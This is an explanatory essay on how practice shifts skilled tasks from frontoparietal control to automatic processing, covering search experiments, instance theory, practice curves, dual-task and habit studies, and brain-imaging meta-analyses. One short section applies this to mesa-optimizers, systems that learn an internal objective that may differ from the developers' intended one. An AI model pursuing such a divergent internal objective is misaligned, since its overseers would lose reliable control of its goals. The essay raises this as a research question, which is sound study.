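# How practice moves skilled tasks from frontoparietal control to automatic processing, and what this suggests about learned search in neural networks

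## Controlled processing, automatic processing and the frontoparietal network

Someone learning to touch-type reads a letter, looks for its key, picks a finger, presses, and checks the screen. On the first day, being asked a question makes them stop typing. A year later, they type whole phrases while thinking about what to write next, can often answer a question without pausing, and may struggle to say which key is to the left of the G. On a keyboard with a different layout, they keep making the old keystrokes.

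Psychologists describe this change as a shift from controlled to automatic processing. Besides typing, it occurs in simple tasks such as visual search, arithmetic with letters of the alphabet and judging whether a string of letters is a word, according to *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, an experiment on counting dots. A new task engages areas of the frontal and parietal lobes that also respond to many unrelated tasks, and after practice those areas usually respond less. Neuroscientists still dispute whether the areas have stopped contributing or contribute as much as before with less activity. A similar question arises for any artificial neural network that solves problems by searching through options. Further training could keep the search or replace it with learned responses.

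### Controlled and automatic processes

The standard definitions of controlled and automatic processes come from Shiffrin and Schneider's *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (1977). They studied how people find memorized letters or digits among others flashing past on a screen, and described long-term memory as a large set of linked nodes. A controlled process is a temporary sequence of nodes that a person has to activate by paying attention each time. An automatic process is a sequence that nearly always becomes active when a particular input arrives, without needing attention or active control.

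Most of the other differences follow from this one. A person can run only one controlled sequence at a time without interference, unless the sequences are slow enough to interleave. But controlled processes are quick to set up, easy to alter, and usable in new situations. An automatic process relies on fairly permanent connections in long-term memory, so it takes a lot of practice to develop (performance may keep improving for thousands of trials) and is hard to suppress or change afterwards. Once triggered, it runs to completion. The trigger includes the context. In Shiffrin and Schneider's example, a red light makes a driver brake, but makes the same person on foot stop walking or check the traffic.

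In the search task, controlled processing means comparing the characters on the screen with the memorized ones, one after another. After enough practice with a consistent mapping, where a given character always requires the same response, the target draws attention by itself and the person skips the comparisons. Shiffrin and Schneider also assumed that people store in long-term memory what they attend to and process in a controlled way, and that automatic processes do not directly cause new learning. If they are right, a beginner cannot skip the slow, controlled stage, because it builds the automatic one. Their search experiments did not isolate these assumptions.

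### A bundle of properties

The features of automatic processing, such as speed, low effort and difficulty of stopping, need not occur together. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, defines each feature separately. A process is fast if it takes little time, and efficient if it needs little attentional capacity. On her account, a person controls a process when they have a goal about it and that goal brings about the desired state. A process that starts without any intention to start it therefore escapes control in a different way from one that continues despite an intention to stop it.

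None of these definitions implies the others, and experiments show that the features do not always occur together. Moors reviews some studies in which a stop signal that people did not consciously see still halted or delayed their responses. This is control without awareness, which the traditional view rules out. *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing* goes further, arguing that attention and task demands alter so many supposedly automatic effects that it is difficult to find any process that meets all the classical criteria. Awareness is an especially poor guide to whether a process is automatic or controlled. Shiffrin and Schneider themselves described "veiled" control processes, such as the serial comparison of items in short-term memory, which run too quickly for people to notice but still use limited capacity.

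Moors recommends that anyone who calls a process automatic should specify which features they mean. This matters for practised skills because different features need different tests. Keystroke times measure a typist's speed. To measure effort, an experimenter adds a second task, such as remembering digits, and looks at the dual-task cost, which is the loss of speed or accuracy when people do two tasks together instead of alone. To test whether typing is hard to stop or change, the experimenter has to ask the typist to halt in mid-word or to use a keyboard with two keys swapped. The same person could do well on one of these tests after a month and on another only much later. Response times alone therefore cannot show whether the typist still needs attention, because a controlled process can become faster without becoming automatic.

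### The frontoparietal control network

The network's frontal areas lie on the outer surface of the frontal lobes. Its parietal areas lie in and around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe towards the top and back of the head. These areas work with the anterior cingulate and neighbouring cortex on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and with part of the insula, which is folded beneath the outer surface of the brain. Fedorenko (2014), in *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, lists several names for the network: "task-positive network", "cognitive control network", "fronto-parietal attention network" and "multiple-demand system". Its boundaries differ slightly from one author to the next. "Frontoparietal control network" covers roughly the same areas.

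For a precise map, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, used scans of 449 people and an atlas that divides the cortex of each hemisphere into 180 areas. They looked for areas that responded more to the demanding side of three comparisons:

- remembering which picture appeared two steps earlier, against recognizing a fixed target;
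- working out whether two pairs of shapes differ in the same respect, against a simple match;
- doing spoken sums, against listening to stories.

Ten areas per hemisphere formed a core with the strongest responses and the closest links to one another, and 17 more surrounded it. Each area had modest preferences among the tasks, but they all tended to become active together. (Researchers also use "fronto-parietal network" for a set of areas whose activity rises and falls together in people at rest. The areas that Assem and colleagues found are concentrated there but extend into three other resting networks, so the two are not identical.)

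Researchers call this network domain-general because it responds to such different material, and this holds during learning too. In *Task learning is subserved by a domain-general brain network*, Yeon, Larson and colleagues (2024) had 45 people learn six new tasks in the scanner, including judging the tilt of striped patterns, rating their own confidence, and pressing buttons in the order of digits on a screen. On all six, the same frontoparietal areas were more active in the first block of 30 trials than in the second, and the difference was larger for versions that required more new learning. Sixty trials are far too few for automatic processing in Shiffrin and Schneider's sense, so the result concerns the first minutes of learning a task. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* describes the network as minimally engaged by overlearned tasks, but active again when conditions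 change and a habitual response no longer fits.

Some evidence also comes from outside human brain imaging. Assem and colleagues cite patients in whom damage to particular frontal and parietal regions disorganizes behaviour and lowers fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In macaque monkeys, single neurons in what are probably the corresponding areas often respond to combinations of task features, and the information they carry changes with the task. We would expect this of cortex that can serve many different functions.

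Primary visual and auditory areas, by contrast, respond to a given stimulus in much the same way whatever the person is trying to do, and auditory cortex responds to sounds even during sleep. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, tested how much the response of language areas depends on the task. Fifty-two people read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonsense words, with tasks that ranged from pressing a button at the end to answering a question about the meaning. The language areas responded more to sentences than to nonsense in every version, although tasks about meaning raised the response somewhat. The control network responded to sentences and nonsense alike once people had a task to do with them. From the activity patterns, the researchers could decode the stimulus more easily in the language areas and the task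 more easily in the control network. Motor cortex is specialized in a similar sense, because a typist needs it to move the fingers both as a beginner and after years of practice.

### What functional MRI measures

Most of these findings depend on functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen distorts the magnetic field around it and weakens the scanner's signal, as the 2026 review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* explains. When neurons in a region become more active, they use more oxygen, but blood flow to the region typically rises more than enough to replace it. This leaves less deoxygenated haemoglobin in the region, so the signal rises. It is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

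The changes in brain signal during a task are small. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people doing arithmetic and compared the results with those from an easy control task. In areas where the BOLD signal rose, it rose by 0.37%, blood flow by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. Every such figure is a difference between two conditions, so an "active" area is one with a stronger signal in the task than in the baseline the experimenters chose.

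Researchers still disagree about how faithfully the BOLD signal follows neural activity. Epp and colleagues reported that in about 40% of the voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures) with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* reanalysed the same data and found that the oxygen estimates varied so much between people that 77.2% of the voxels could not be classified either way. In the remaining voxels, a rise in the BOLD signal nearly always went with greater oxygen use, but drops below baseline were a much less reliable guide to oxygen use. This is mildly reassuring for research on practice, at least where the signal in a control area starts clearly above baseline and then moves back towards it. However, a smaller rise does not show what the neurons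 are doing differently.

### Two readings of a fall in activity

According to the efficiency account, control areas still do the practised task, but faster or with less activity. According to the withdrawal account, they no longer take part, because other circuits do the task.

In *Human Functional Neuroimaging of Brain Changes Associated with Practice*, Kelly and Garavan (2005) reviewed the imaging literature and described possible mechanisms for both efficiency and withdrawal. Efficiency could come from a sharpened response, in which only a minority of the neurons in a circuit still fire strongly. For withdrawal they drew on an earlier idea of "scaffolding", in which prefrontal, cingulate and parietal areas support unskilled performance until the brain has stored the necessary associations in areas specific to the task. The underlying operations stay the same. Kelly and Garavan distinguish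 this from a more radical change in which the practised person is, cognitively, doing a different task. A child who first counts up to get 6 + 7 and later just remembers 13 would be an example. Either change could take the control areas out of the task.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart from a scan. As Kelly and Garavan point out, an area that no longer passes the statistical threshold may have stopped contributing, or it may still be working at a level just above baseline. It is also hard to tell whether an area is active for less time, less strongly or on fewer trials. Suppose a control area fires for 800 milliseconds per trial on the first day and for 400 milliseconds, at the same rate, after a month. Blood flow responds over seconds, so the BOLD signal roughly adds up the activity in each trial and falls by about half. Averaged over a session, the signal would fall by about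 as much if the area fired half as strongly for the full 800 milliseconds, or if it withdrew from half of the trials and worked exactly as before on the rest.

Disrupting a control area should hurt performance on a practised task if the area still does part of the task, and should have little effect if it no longer does. The involvement of control areas might also differ between parts of one skill. For example, a typist's control areas could stop helping to choose keys but still help to choose words.

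### Search, heuristics and mesa-optimizers

Discussing artificial networks requires three more terms. Explicit search means generating candidate actions or answers when making a decision and comparing them, as a chess program does when it tries out moves, evaluates the resulting positions and picks the best move. A learned heuristic is a stored mapping from situation to response that needs no such comparison, as when a network takes in a chess position and outputs a move in a single pass. Learning a fast mapping to avoid repeating a computation for every problem is also called amortized inference. A mesa-optimizer is a system that has learned through training to search for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally. A chess program whose search a programmer wrote is therefore not a mesa-optimizer, and neither is a network that plays well using only heuristics.

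Safety researchers want to know whether training would keep or remove a mesa-optimizer, because its internal objective might differ from the one the developers trained for. The brain is relevant because it is a learning system in which general computation seems to give way to specialized responses once a task is familiar. On the withdrawal account, practice replaces the general computation for that task. On the efficiency account, the computation remains but is harder to detect, so the brain would give much less reason to hope that training removes internal search.

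Controlled processing corresponds only loosely to search. It is the broader category, since Shiffrin and Schneider count silently repeating a phone number as a controlled process, although it involves no comparison of candidates. More importantly, a typist who no longer needs the control network to find the keys still has that network and will use it on the next unfamiliar task. Even clear evidence that the network withdraws with practice would therefore show only that practice removes control from one task, not that learning removes the system's capacity for control.

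## Behavioural experiments on practice

### Searching for letters and digits

Shiffrin and Schneider based their distinction between two kinds of processing on a search task. In each trial, a person memorized one to four characters and then watched twenty frames shown without pauses. Each frame had four positions arranged in a square, with characters in one to four of them and random dots in the rest. On half of the trials, one frame contained a memorized character, called the target, which the person had to detect. The other characters in the frames were distractors. The load was the number of memorized characters multiplied by the number in each frame. With four characters in memory and two per frame, someone who checks them one by one must make up to eight comparisons before the next frame appears.

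The most important factor was whether characters kept the same role from trial to trial. Under consistent mapping, a target character never appeared as a distractor. For example, the targets might always be digits and the distractors always consonants. Under varied mapping, a character such as J could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

With varied mapping, people missed many more targets as the load rose. A simple serial model fitted their results. It compares each memorized character in turn with every character in the frame and stops at a match. Each comparison takes time, as does each switch to the next memorized character. With consistent mapping, load made almost no difference, and people found even the largest load easier than the smallest load under varied mapping.

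This comparison had a flaw, which Shiffrin and Schneider pointed out themselves. Only the consistent condition used digits among letters, and people have years of experience in telling the two apart. So they trained four new people with consonants only, taking the targets from one half of the alphabet and the distractors from the other. Each person memorized four letters and saw two per frame, at 200 milliseconds a frame. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%, while false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. All four said that they had kept rehearsing the memorized letters for roughly the first 600 trials and then gradually stopped noticing any such effort. With frames of only 120 milliseconds, they ended up detecting about 82% of targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated from their earlier data that a controlled search would have needed 600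 to 800 milliseconds per frame to do as well. (When they swapped the targets and distractors, performance fell below its starting level.)

These four people might still have been doing the same search, only several times faster. An experiment with two targets in a trial makes this less likely. With varied mapping, people did worst when the targets came in successive frames, and did better with two identical targets than with two different ones. With consistent mapping, they did worst when the targets appeared together, and did better with different targets. A faster search might explain the change in timing, because it could finish with one target before the next frame arrived, but it is harder to see why speed would make identical targets more difficult than different ones.

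### A race between memory and calculation

If practice replaces one process with another, something has to build the replacement. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that people begin by working out the answer and end by remembering it. The theory works as follows:

1. A beginner uses an algorithm, a slow general procedure that is good enough to do the task.
2. Paying attention to a problem stores a separate record of that encounter, called an instance. It includes the person's goal, the stimulus, how they interpreted it and what response they made.
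3. Paying attention to the same problem again retrieves the stored instances. Each takes a variable amount of time to arrive.
4. The algorithm and all the instances run in parallel, and the person can respond as soon as the first of them finishes.

People speed up because having more instances in the race makes it more likely that at least one will be retrieved quickly. Neither the algorithm nor the retrieval of any single instance gets faster.

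Suppose the algorithm always takes 1,000 milliseconds, and the time to retrieve each instance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2,000 milliseconds. The chance that a single instance has not been retrieved after 1,000 milliseconds is e^(−1000/2000), or 61%, so memory wins 39% of races after one trial. After N trials, the algorithm wins only if none of the N instances is retrieved within 1,000 milliseconds, which has a probability of e^(−N/2). Memory therefore wins 92% of races after five trials and 99% after ten. The average response time is (2000/N) × (1 − e^(−N/2)) milliseconds. It falls from 1,000 milliseconds at the start to 787 after one trial, 367 after five and 199 after ten, even though retrieving a single instance takes twice as long on average as running the algorithm.

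The race offers another explanation of why load stops mattering. Load affects the algorithm, so its effect fades as the algorithm wins less often. In Logan's simulations, the difference between a fast and a slow algorithm shrank from 97 milliseconds on the first presentation of an item to 15 milliseconds on the 32nd, although neither algorithm had changed.

Varied mapping blocks the improvement because the stored instances call for different responses, so people have to fall back on the algorithm. On this account, people still store the instances, and Logan tested this with strings of letters. One group always judged whether a string was a word, while another alternated between that judgement and whether they could pronounce the string. The alternating group sped up less, at least when they had started with the word judgement. Yet when Logan asked everyone how often each string had appeared,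 the two groups were equally accurate. This counts against theories in which conflicting practice cancels out and leaves nothing in memory, although people could store both a record of each encounter and, separately, the strength of each response.

### Alphabet arithmetic

Logan's clearest example of the shift to memory is alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. Beginners count through the alphabet, and unlike most mental procedures, this counting is visible in their response times. Each step adds 400 to 500 milliseconds to the roughly 1,000 milliseconds needed for everything else.

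He trained people on equations that added the numbers 2 to 5 to ten letters, with a true and a false version of each. They saw each of the 80 problems 72 times over 12 sessions. By the last session, each extra counting step added almost no time, so adding 5 took hardly longer than adding 2. In a 13th session, the problems used letters from the other half of the alphabet, and each step again added about 400 milliseconds. People seem to have learned the answers to particular problems, since a general improvement in counting should have made them faster with the new letters too.

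Several people deliberately memorized the problems with a 5 because they were the hardest, so learning was not always a passive, gradual build-up of instances. When Logan tried the task himself, he used the names of psychologists, remembering E + 5 = J as E. J. Gibson. Response times for the problems with a 5 began to fall more steeply after about 24 presentations, which his basic theory does not predict.

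### The shape of the practice curve

Most practice curves fall steeply at first and then flatten. For decades, psychologists described them with a power law:

T = a + bN^(−c)

T is the response time after N practice trials, a is the time the person approaches with unlimited practice, b is the amount by which practice can reduce the time, and c sets how quickly the time falls. For true equations with an addend of 2, Logan fitted values of 384 milliseconds for a, 2,052 milliseconds for b and 0.317 for c. With these values, the predicted time falls from 2,436 milliseconds on the first presentation to 1,373 on the tenth and 913 on the 72nd, so more than two thirds of the improvement comes in the first ten presentations.

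Instance theory leads to such a curve because the fastest of N random times tends to shrink as a power of N. Logan also derived the less obvious prediction that the variability of response times should shrink with the same exponent c. His data fit this quite well for both alphabet arithmetic and judging whether strings were words.

However, the power law may come partly from averaging. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort refitted 17 sets of practice data separately for each person and condition, and found that an exponential curve usually fitted better:

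T = a + be^(−rN)

If learning follows an exponential curve, each practice trial achieves the same fraction of the remaining possible improvement, whereas under a power law that fraction shrinks with practice. A group's average can follow a power law even if no member's curve does, because everyone contributes to the early gains but only the slow learners are still improving later. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* mentions an extensive simulation study that confirmed this effect of averaging.

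Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, reanalysed the same 17 data sets with a method that also penalizes curves for flexibility. An exponential form performed best in 15 of them, and the ordinary power law in none. In 13 of the 17, the best curve included an initial period of slow improvement before the rapid phase. Three of the four researchers had also written the 2000 paper, so this is not an independent check, but the newer method addressed a reasonable worry about the first result.

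This fits poorly with instance theory, which derives the power law from its central mechanism. It fits better with the broader idea that people shift from calculating to remembering, since we would expect an initial delay if they rely on the algorithm for a while before memory becomes useful.

The shift may also be more abrupt than a race implies. Timothy Rickard trained people on invented arithmetic problems and found that they relied entirely on memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. A power law described their times within each strategy but not across the whole of practice. Instead of a race, he proposed that people use the algorithm on some trials and memory on others, in proportions that change with practice. Evans and colleagues also looked at Rickard's later data on difficult alphabet arithmetic, where 71% of the individual practice curves had a sharp drop. In around half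 of all the curves, people occasionally went back to the slow method after the drop. A smooth average over many problems can therefore hide sudden changes on each one, and a gradual fall in brain activity could hide them too.

### Doing two tasks at once

Someone who answers from memory might still have to attend to the task, so doing a second task at the same time would worsen their performance. A common explanation of this dual-task interference is that people can choose only one response at a time (a central bottleneck), so the second choice has to wait even if they can perceive both stimuli at once.

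Schumacher and colleagues trained people to press a key in response to something they saw and to speak in response to something they heard. The two stimuli came at the same time, and people had to treat both tasks as equally important. After enough training, they did the two tasks together about as efficiently as separately, which Stefani, Sauter and Mack (2025) describe as "perfect time-sharing" in *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation*.

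Practice can remove the delay from doing two tasks at once just by shortening the processing, so the loss of that delay is not good evidence by itself that the processing has become automatic. Suppose a beginner has to press a key for one stimulus and respond aloud to a tone. They choose the key between 150 and 350 milliseconds after the stimuli appear, and recognize the tone at 250 milliseconds, so choosing what to say has to wait 100 milliseconds. If practice shortens the choice of key to 80 milliseconds, it ends at 230 milliseconds, before they recognize the tone. The delay is then zero, although they still cannot choose two responses at once.

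Researchers disagree about which of these happens. Ruthruff and colleagues trained people on the auditory task, the visual task or both, and then tested everyone on the two together. Stefani and colleagues report that Ruthruff's group concluded that people can bypass the bottleneck when at least one task has become automatic, mainly if the tasks are simple and compatible. Maquestiaux and colleagues reported further evidence for this in younger adults, and emphasized that the response has to suit the stimulus. But Strobach and Schubert found no sign of automatic processing in young adults, even under the conditions they considered best for producing it. Strobach's group attributed the gains from practice to faster perception and response choice in the auditory task. Other researchers have used brain imaging to look for shorter stages of this kind.

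A lower dual-task cost could even come from better control. Liepelt and colleagues found that people who had practised both single and dual tasks did better than people who had practised only single tasks, including when one of the two tasks changed. Those who practised both seem to have learned how to coordinate tasks, which suggests that practice changed more than each task on its own. The benefit has limits, since a later experiment that changed both tasks found no difference between the groups.

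Stefani and colleagues tested whether preparation of this kind helps with three tasks. Over nine sessions, 13 students practised pressing a key for the position of a circle and saying whether a tone was high or low, separately and together. They and 14 students without this preparation then spent eight sessions on a version that added a foot pedal for the colour of the circle. The prepared group started with an advantage, but it shrank over the sessions, and people still performed worse when doing several tasks at once, despite all the practice. Whether practice eliminates this interference can therefore depend heavily on which tasks researchers combine. The remaining interference does not show that the original pair of tasks still needed control, because the pedal task was new and competed with the key task for vision. The groups were also small, and nine other people had dropped out after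 the preparation phase.

### Limiting the time to respond

A practised response can also be present without affecting what a person does. Psychologists often define a habit as an association between a stimulus and a response, in contrast to an action that someone takes because they want its result. An ordinary accuracy test will miss a habit if the person has enough time to override it.

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) used a forced-response task to control how long people had to prepare each response. In this task, the experimenter sets when the person must respond and varies how long before then the stimulus appears. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, the participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other practised only until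 they knew the pairs, which took about 40 trials on average. Both groups then had to learn a new version in which two of the stimuli had swapped keys.

When they had little time, people in the extensively trained group pressed the old key more often than the other group did. With more than 600 milliseconds to prepare, the groups did not differ. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that the old response remains active, and that people make it when they have too little time to prepare the slower, goal-directed one. This resembles Logan's race model, except that the fast response is now wrong, so the person does better by waiting.

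Other experiments broadly agree. As *The evaluation of devaluation* reports, Martínez-López and colleagues found that extensively trained people could adjust to new pairings but took longer to produce the correct response. Luque and colleagues found that people were slower when they correctly changed a response because its outcome had lost its value, and more so after more training, but only under time pressure.

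However, *Does time pressure reveal habits?* found that time limits had different effects when the correct key changed than when the value of the outcome changed. The first test requires people to select another action and the second requires them to withhold one, so the two may measure different aspects of habit. People can also sometimes control a habit when time is short. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, at least half of the participants given a limit of 600 milliseconds seemed to adjust how much a practised sequence influenced them, depending on whether it fitted their current goal. That estimate comes from fitting a computational model to their choices, so it is less direct than a count of errors.

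Haith and Krakauer distinguish three effects of practice: greater skill, stronger habit and reduced load. The practice curve measures only skill. Hardwick's participants would have shown no sign of a habit if they had always had one second to respond, and the experiment did not measure how much attention they needed. Someone who performs just as well while doing another task may still be able to change their response easily.

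### Faster control or no control

In the worked example of the race, the average response time fell from 1,000 milliseconds to 199 because memory took over from an algorithm that stayed the same. An algorithm that sped up by the same amount without help from memory would produce the same average. With a suitable spread of times across trials, it could also match the whole distribution.

Tests with new items can rule out a speed-up that applies to every problem. In alphabet arithmetic, the extra time for each counting step returned when people were given new letters, which makes it hard to argue that they had simply become quicker at counting. But they might have become quicker at counting only on the problems they had practised. Even if they were retrieving those answers from memory instead, retrieval can itself require control.

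It is also unclear whether people ever stop running the algorithm. In a pure race, they start it on every trial, even if memory nearly always wins. Logan also allowed that they might at some point trust their memory and abandon the algorithm. Once memory wins 99% of races, the two possibilities predict almost identical response times. If people still start the algorithm, the control areas would begin running it on every trial, and would stop early if the person broke off the calculation on finding the answer. If people abandon the algorithm, those areas would no longer run it, though they might still help to retrieve the remembered answer or check it before the person responds.

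## Brain scans before and after practice

If people stop calculating once they can remember the answer, the brain areas that did the calculating should become less active. Raichle and colleagues saw this kind of change in 1994, after about 15 minutes of practice. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which maps blood flow with a radioactive tracer, to scan people as they produced a verb for each noun on a list. As Kelly and Garavan describe the study, people went through the list several times, and the researchers then scanned them again with the old list and with a new one. By then people answered the old list faster and gave stock answers for about 90% of the nouns. The anterior cingulate, the left prefrontal cortex and the right cerebellum had become less active, and an area around the insula had become more active. With the new list, the frontal areas became active again and activity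 around the insula fell.

The new list was an important check because tiredness or getting used to the scanner could also lower the signal over a session, but neither effect should disappear when the nouns change. The effect of practice was tied to the practiced items, as Logan found with new letters in alphabet arithmetic.

### Scaffolding and storage

In 1998, Petersen and colleagues explained such results by suggesting that control areas act as scaffolding, supporting performance only until the brain has stored what it needs. If so, practice should reduce activity in those areas and increase it in the areas that store the learned material or carry out the task, such as motor cortex for a movement.

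Kelly and Garavan call this pattern redistribution. The task involves roughly the same brain areas after practice as before, but their shares of the activity have changed. They call the more radical change reorganization, in which the practised person is in effect doing a different task and relies on different areas. In one of their examples, a study of mirror reading by Poldrack and colleagues, people judged whether mirror-reversed strings of letters were words. Beginners have to turn the letters round in their minds. After more than two weeks of training, activity had fallen in the visual pathway that handles spatial relations and risen in the one that recognizes objects, as if people now knew the reversed words by sight.

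To tell the two patterns apart, Kelly and Garavan suggest asking whether the control areas have dropped out of an otherwise stable map, and whether people still perform the mental operations of early practice. The second question is decisive, but a scan cannot answer it. For example, Petersen's group treated the verb study as a case of scaffolding, while Kelly and Garavan classify the same images as reorganization, because people had gone from choosing among many possible verbs to recalling the one they had given before. The stock answers make Kelly and Garavan's reading more convincing. If it is right, the frontal areas were needed less because people were recalling recent answers instead of choosing verbs, not because those areas had become better at choosing.

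### Practised and new memory sets

Jansma, Ramsey and colleagues (2001), in *Functional anatomical correlates of controlled and automatic processing*, used a task closer to Shiffrin and Schneider's. People memorized a short set of items and then judged whether a test item belonged to it. In one condition the set kept changing, and in the other people used a constant set they had practised. The researchers compared both conditions with a simple choice task to separate brain activity due to memory from activity due to seeing a stimulus and pressing a button.

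With the practised set, people were faster, more accurate and less variable. Activity was lower in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the frontal lobes), mainly on the left. It was also lower in two other frontal areas on the right and in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. No other area seemed to take over. Jansma and colleagues concluded that controlled and automatic processing use the same areas and differ only in efficiency.

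The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. A stored set of a few letters might produce too little extra activity for a scanner to detect, so the lack of a visible rise is weak evidence that nothing else had taken over. A constant set also removes part of the work, because someone who gets the same letters every time doesn't need to memorize them again.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that this second point matters a good deal. In *Practice Induces Function-Specific Changes in Brain Activity*, van Raalten, Ramsey and colleagues (2008) scanned 11 people who memorized either one letter or five. After two runs in which the sets kept changing, the participants did six runs of about five minutes in which the five-letter set stayed the same. The researchers independently varied the size of the set and whether a test letter appeared, so they could separate brain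 activity during memorizing from brain activity during answering.

Brain activity during memorizing fell after one run in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the cingulate, the parietal cortex on both sides and visual areas, but people did not become reliably faster until the third run. Activity during answering showed no reliable change across the runs when averaged over all the areas involved, although by the fifth run it was lower in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate. Practice also did not reliably shrink the difference in response time between one letter and five. Shiffrin and Schneider, by contrast, had found that load almost stops mattering once search is automatic.

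van Raalten and colleagues describe the early fall as more efficient encoding. A simpler explanation is that there was hardly anything left to encode. In that case the largest fall in this experiment tells us little about how a practised decision works, since the part of the task that involved a decision changed least.

### Pooling the studies

Experiments with a dozen people cannot establish which areas change in general, so several groups have combined their results. The usual method takes the coordinates of the strongest changes reported in each study and tests whether they lie closer together than random points in the brain would.

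Chein and Schneider pooled 29 studies in 2005, using their own method. They found that practice reduced activity across areas involved in control and attention, and increased it mainly towards the back of the brain. But Patel, Spreng and Turner (2013), in *Functional Brain Changes Following Cognitive and Motor Skills Training*, point out that most of these studies compared a trained condition with an untrained one during the scan. As with Jansma's memory sets, the two conditions may differ in more than practice.

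Patel and colleagues therefore included only studies that scanned healthy young adults on the same task before and after training, and excluded those that followed practice within a single session. This left 38 studies, 23 of cognitive training and 15 of motor training. After training, activity fell in the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, the superior parietal cortex, the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate, the right anterior insula and the premotor cortex. These regions roughly match the frontoparietal control network, together with areas that direct attention to the outside world.

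They also found increased activity in the striatum and the default network. The striatum is a group of structures deep in the brain that helps to link situations with rewarded responses. It is a reasonable candidate for the storage half of the scaffolding account, and Patel and colleagues mention the idea that it acts as a memory store for trained performance. The default network is a set of areas that are normally less active during demanding tasks and more active when the mind wanders. A rise there probably means that the task has become easy enough to leave room for other thoughts, so it isn't evidence that these areas have taken over the task.

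Cognitive and motor studies both contributed to most of the larger clusters. This counts against Kelly and Garavan's earlier proposal that practice mainly reduces activity in cognitive tasks, unless people change how they do the task, and increases activity in motor areas during motor tasks. However, the shared pattern rests on few of the 38 studies. Six contributed to the cingulate cluster, three to the main left dorsolateral prefrontal cluster and two to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cluster. The method uses only the locations of reported peaks, so an area can reach significance even if most studies reported no change there.

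A more recent meta-analysis, *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* (Vartanian, Replete and colleagues, 2022), covers a narrower set of tasks. It combined 32 studies with 813 participants, all of whom had trained and been tested on working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. The studies reported almost as many rises in brain activity as falls (176 peaks against 209), but only the falls clustered. The clusters were in parietal areas on both sides of the brain, two areas of the right frontal lobe, and the medial frontal cortex next to the cingulate. Even Olesen and colleagues' study, best known for finding rises, contributed to one of these clusters.

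This result is less secure than it looks. Three earlier meta-analyses of much the same literature found a mix of rises and falls, and Vartanian and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of studies can noticeably change the outcome. They excluded samples with a mean age of 65 or more and studies that tested people on other kinds of task. Two studies from overlapping teams also each contributed to four of the five clusters.

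The lack of shared increases in activity is only weak evidence against the scaffolding account. If practice increases activity in whatever areas suit the task, those areas will differ between a task with spoken letters and one with positions on a grid, and a method that looks for overlap will miss the increases. Vartanian and colleagues offer a similar explanation for finding no change in the striatum.

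The fall in control-area activity after working-memory training is hard to explain by a switch to remembered answers. Many of these studies used the n-back task, in which people compare each item with the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. The correct response to an item depends on what came before it, so no stored answer can replace the comparison. Perhaps people made the comparison with less activity, as the efficiency account holds, or found a less demanding way to make it.

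### From minutes to weeks

Much of the drop in brain activity comes early in practice. Yeon and colleagues taught people six new tasks in the scanner, each with three variants and two blocks of 30 trials per variant. Activity had already fallen by the second block, after a break of less than ten seconds. It fell in frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain and in the left cerebellum, and no area showed an increase at the same statistical threshold.

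To check that one or two tasks were not responsible for the whole result, they located the five areas using five of the six tasks and tested them on the sixth, leaving out each task in turn. Of the 30 tests, 29 showed more activity in the first block, and the exception was the cerebellum in one task. The motor task was the least like the others but gave one of the closest matches to the common pattern. The five areas overlap only partly with the usual maps of the control network, which also include the anterior cingulate and the insula. As activity in the five areas fell, it became slightly more correlated between them.

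Between the two blocks, people became 220 milliseconds faster on the first variant of a task, 124 on the second and 74 on the third. Activity in the frontal and parietal areas also fell most on the first variant and least on the third. This fits the idea that these areas help people set up a new task. But people mostly answered at their own pace, so activity may have fallen simply because they spent a smaller part of the second block deciding.

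Other studies suggest that longer practice may add little to the early fall in activity. Kelly and Garavan describe an experiment by Garavan and colleagues on memory for visual positions. Activity fell in prefrontal, parietal and occipital areas within one 20-minute session of 80 trials, and changed little with further training. In a study by Shadmehr and Holcomb, people learned to reach accurately while a robotic arm pushed against their movements. Between the end of practice and a test five and a half hours later, activity shifted from frontal areas to the parietal cortex and cerebellum. Performance did not change, so faster or better performance cannot explain the shift.

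One of the motor studies in Patel and colleagues' meta-analysis continued well beyond the early stage of practice. Eleven people learned to bend and straighten both wrists in time with a metronome, moving the right wrist twice as fast as the left. They completed more than 10,500 cycles over eight days, and the researchers scanned them before training, after one week and after two. Their accuracy levelled off by the fourth day, but doing a memory task at the same time still reduced it. In the second week, the memory task stopped affecting their accuracy.

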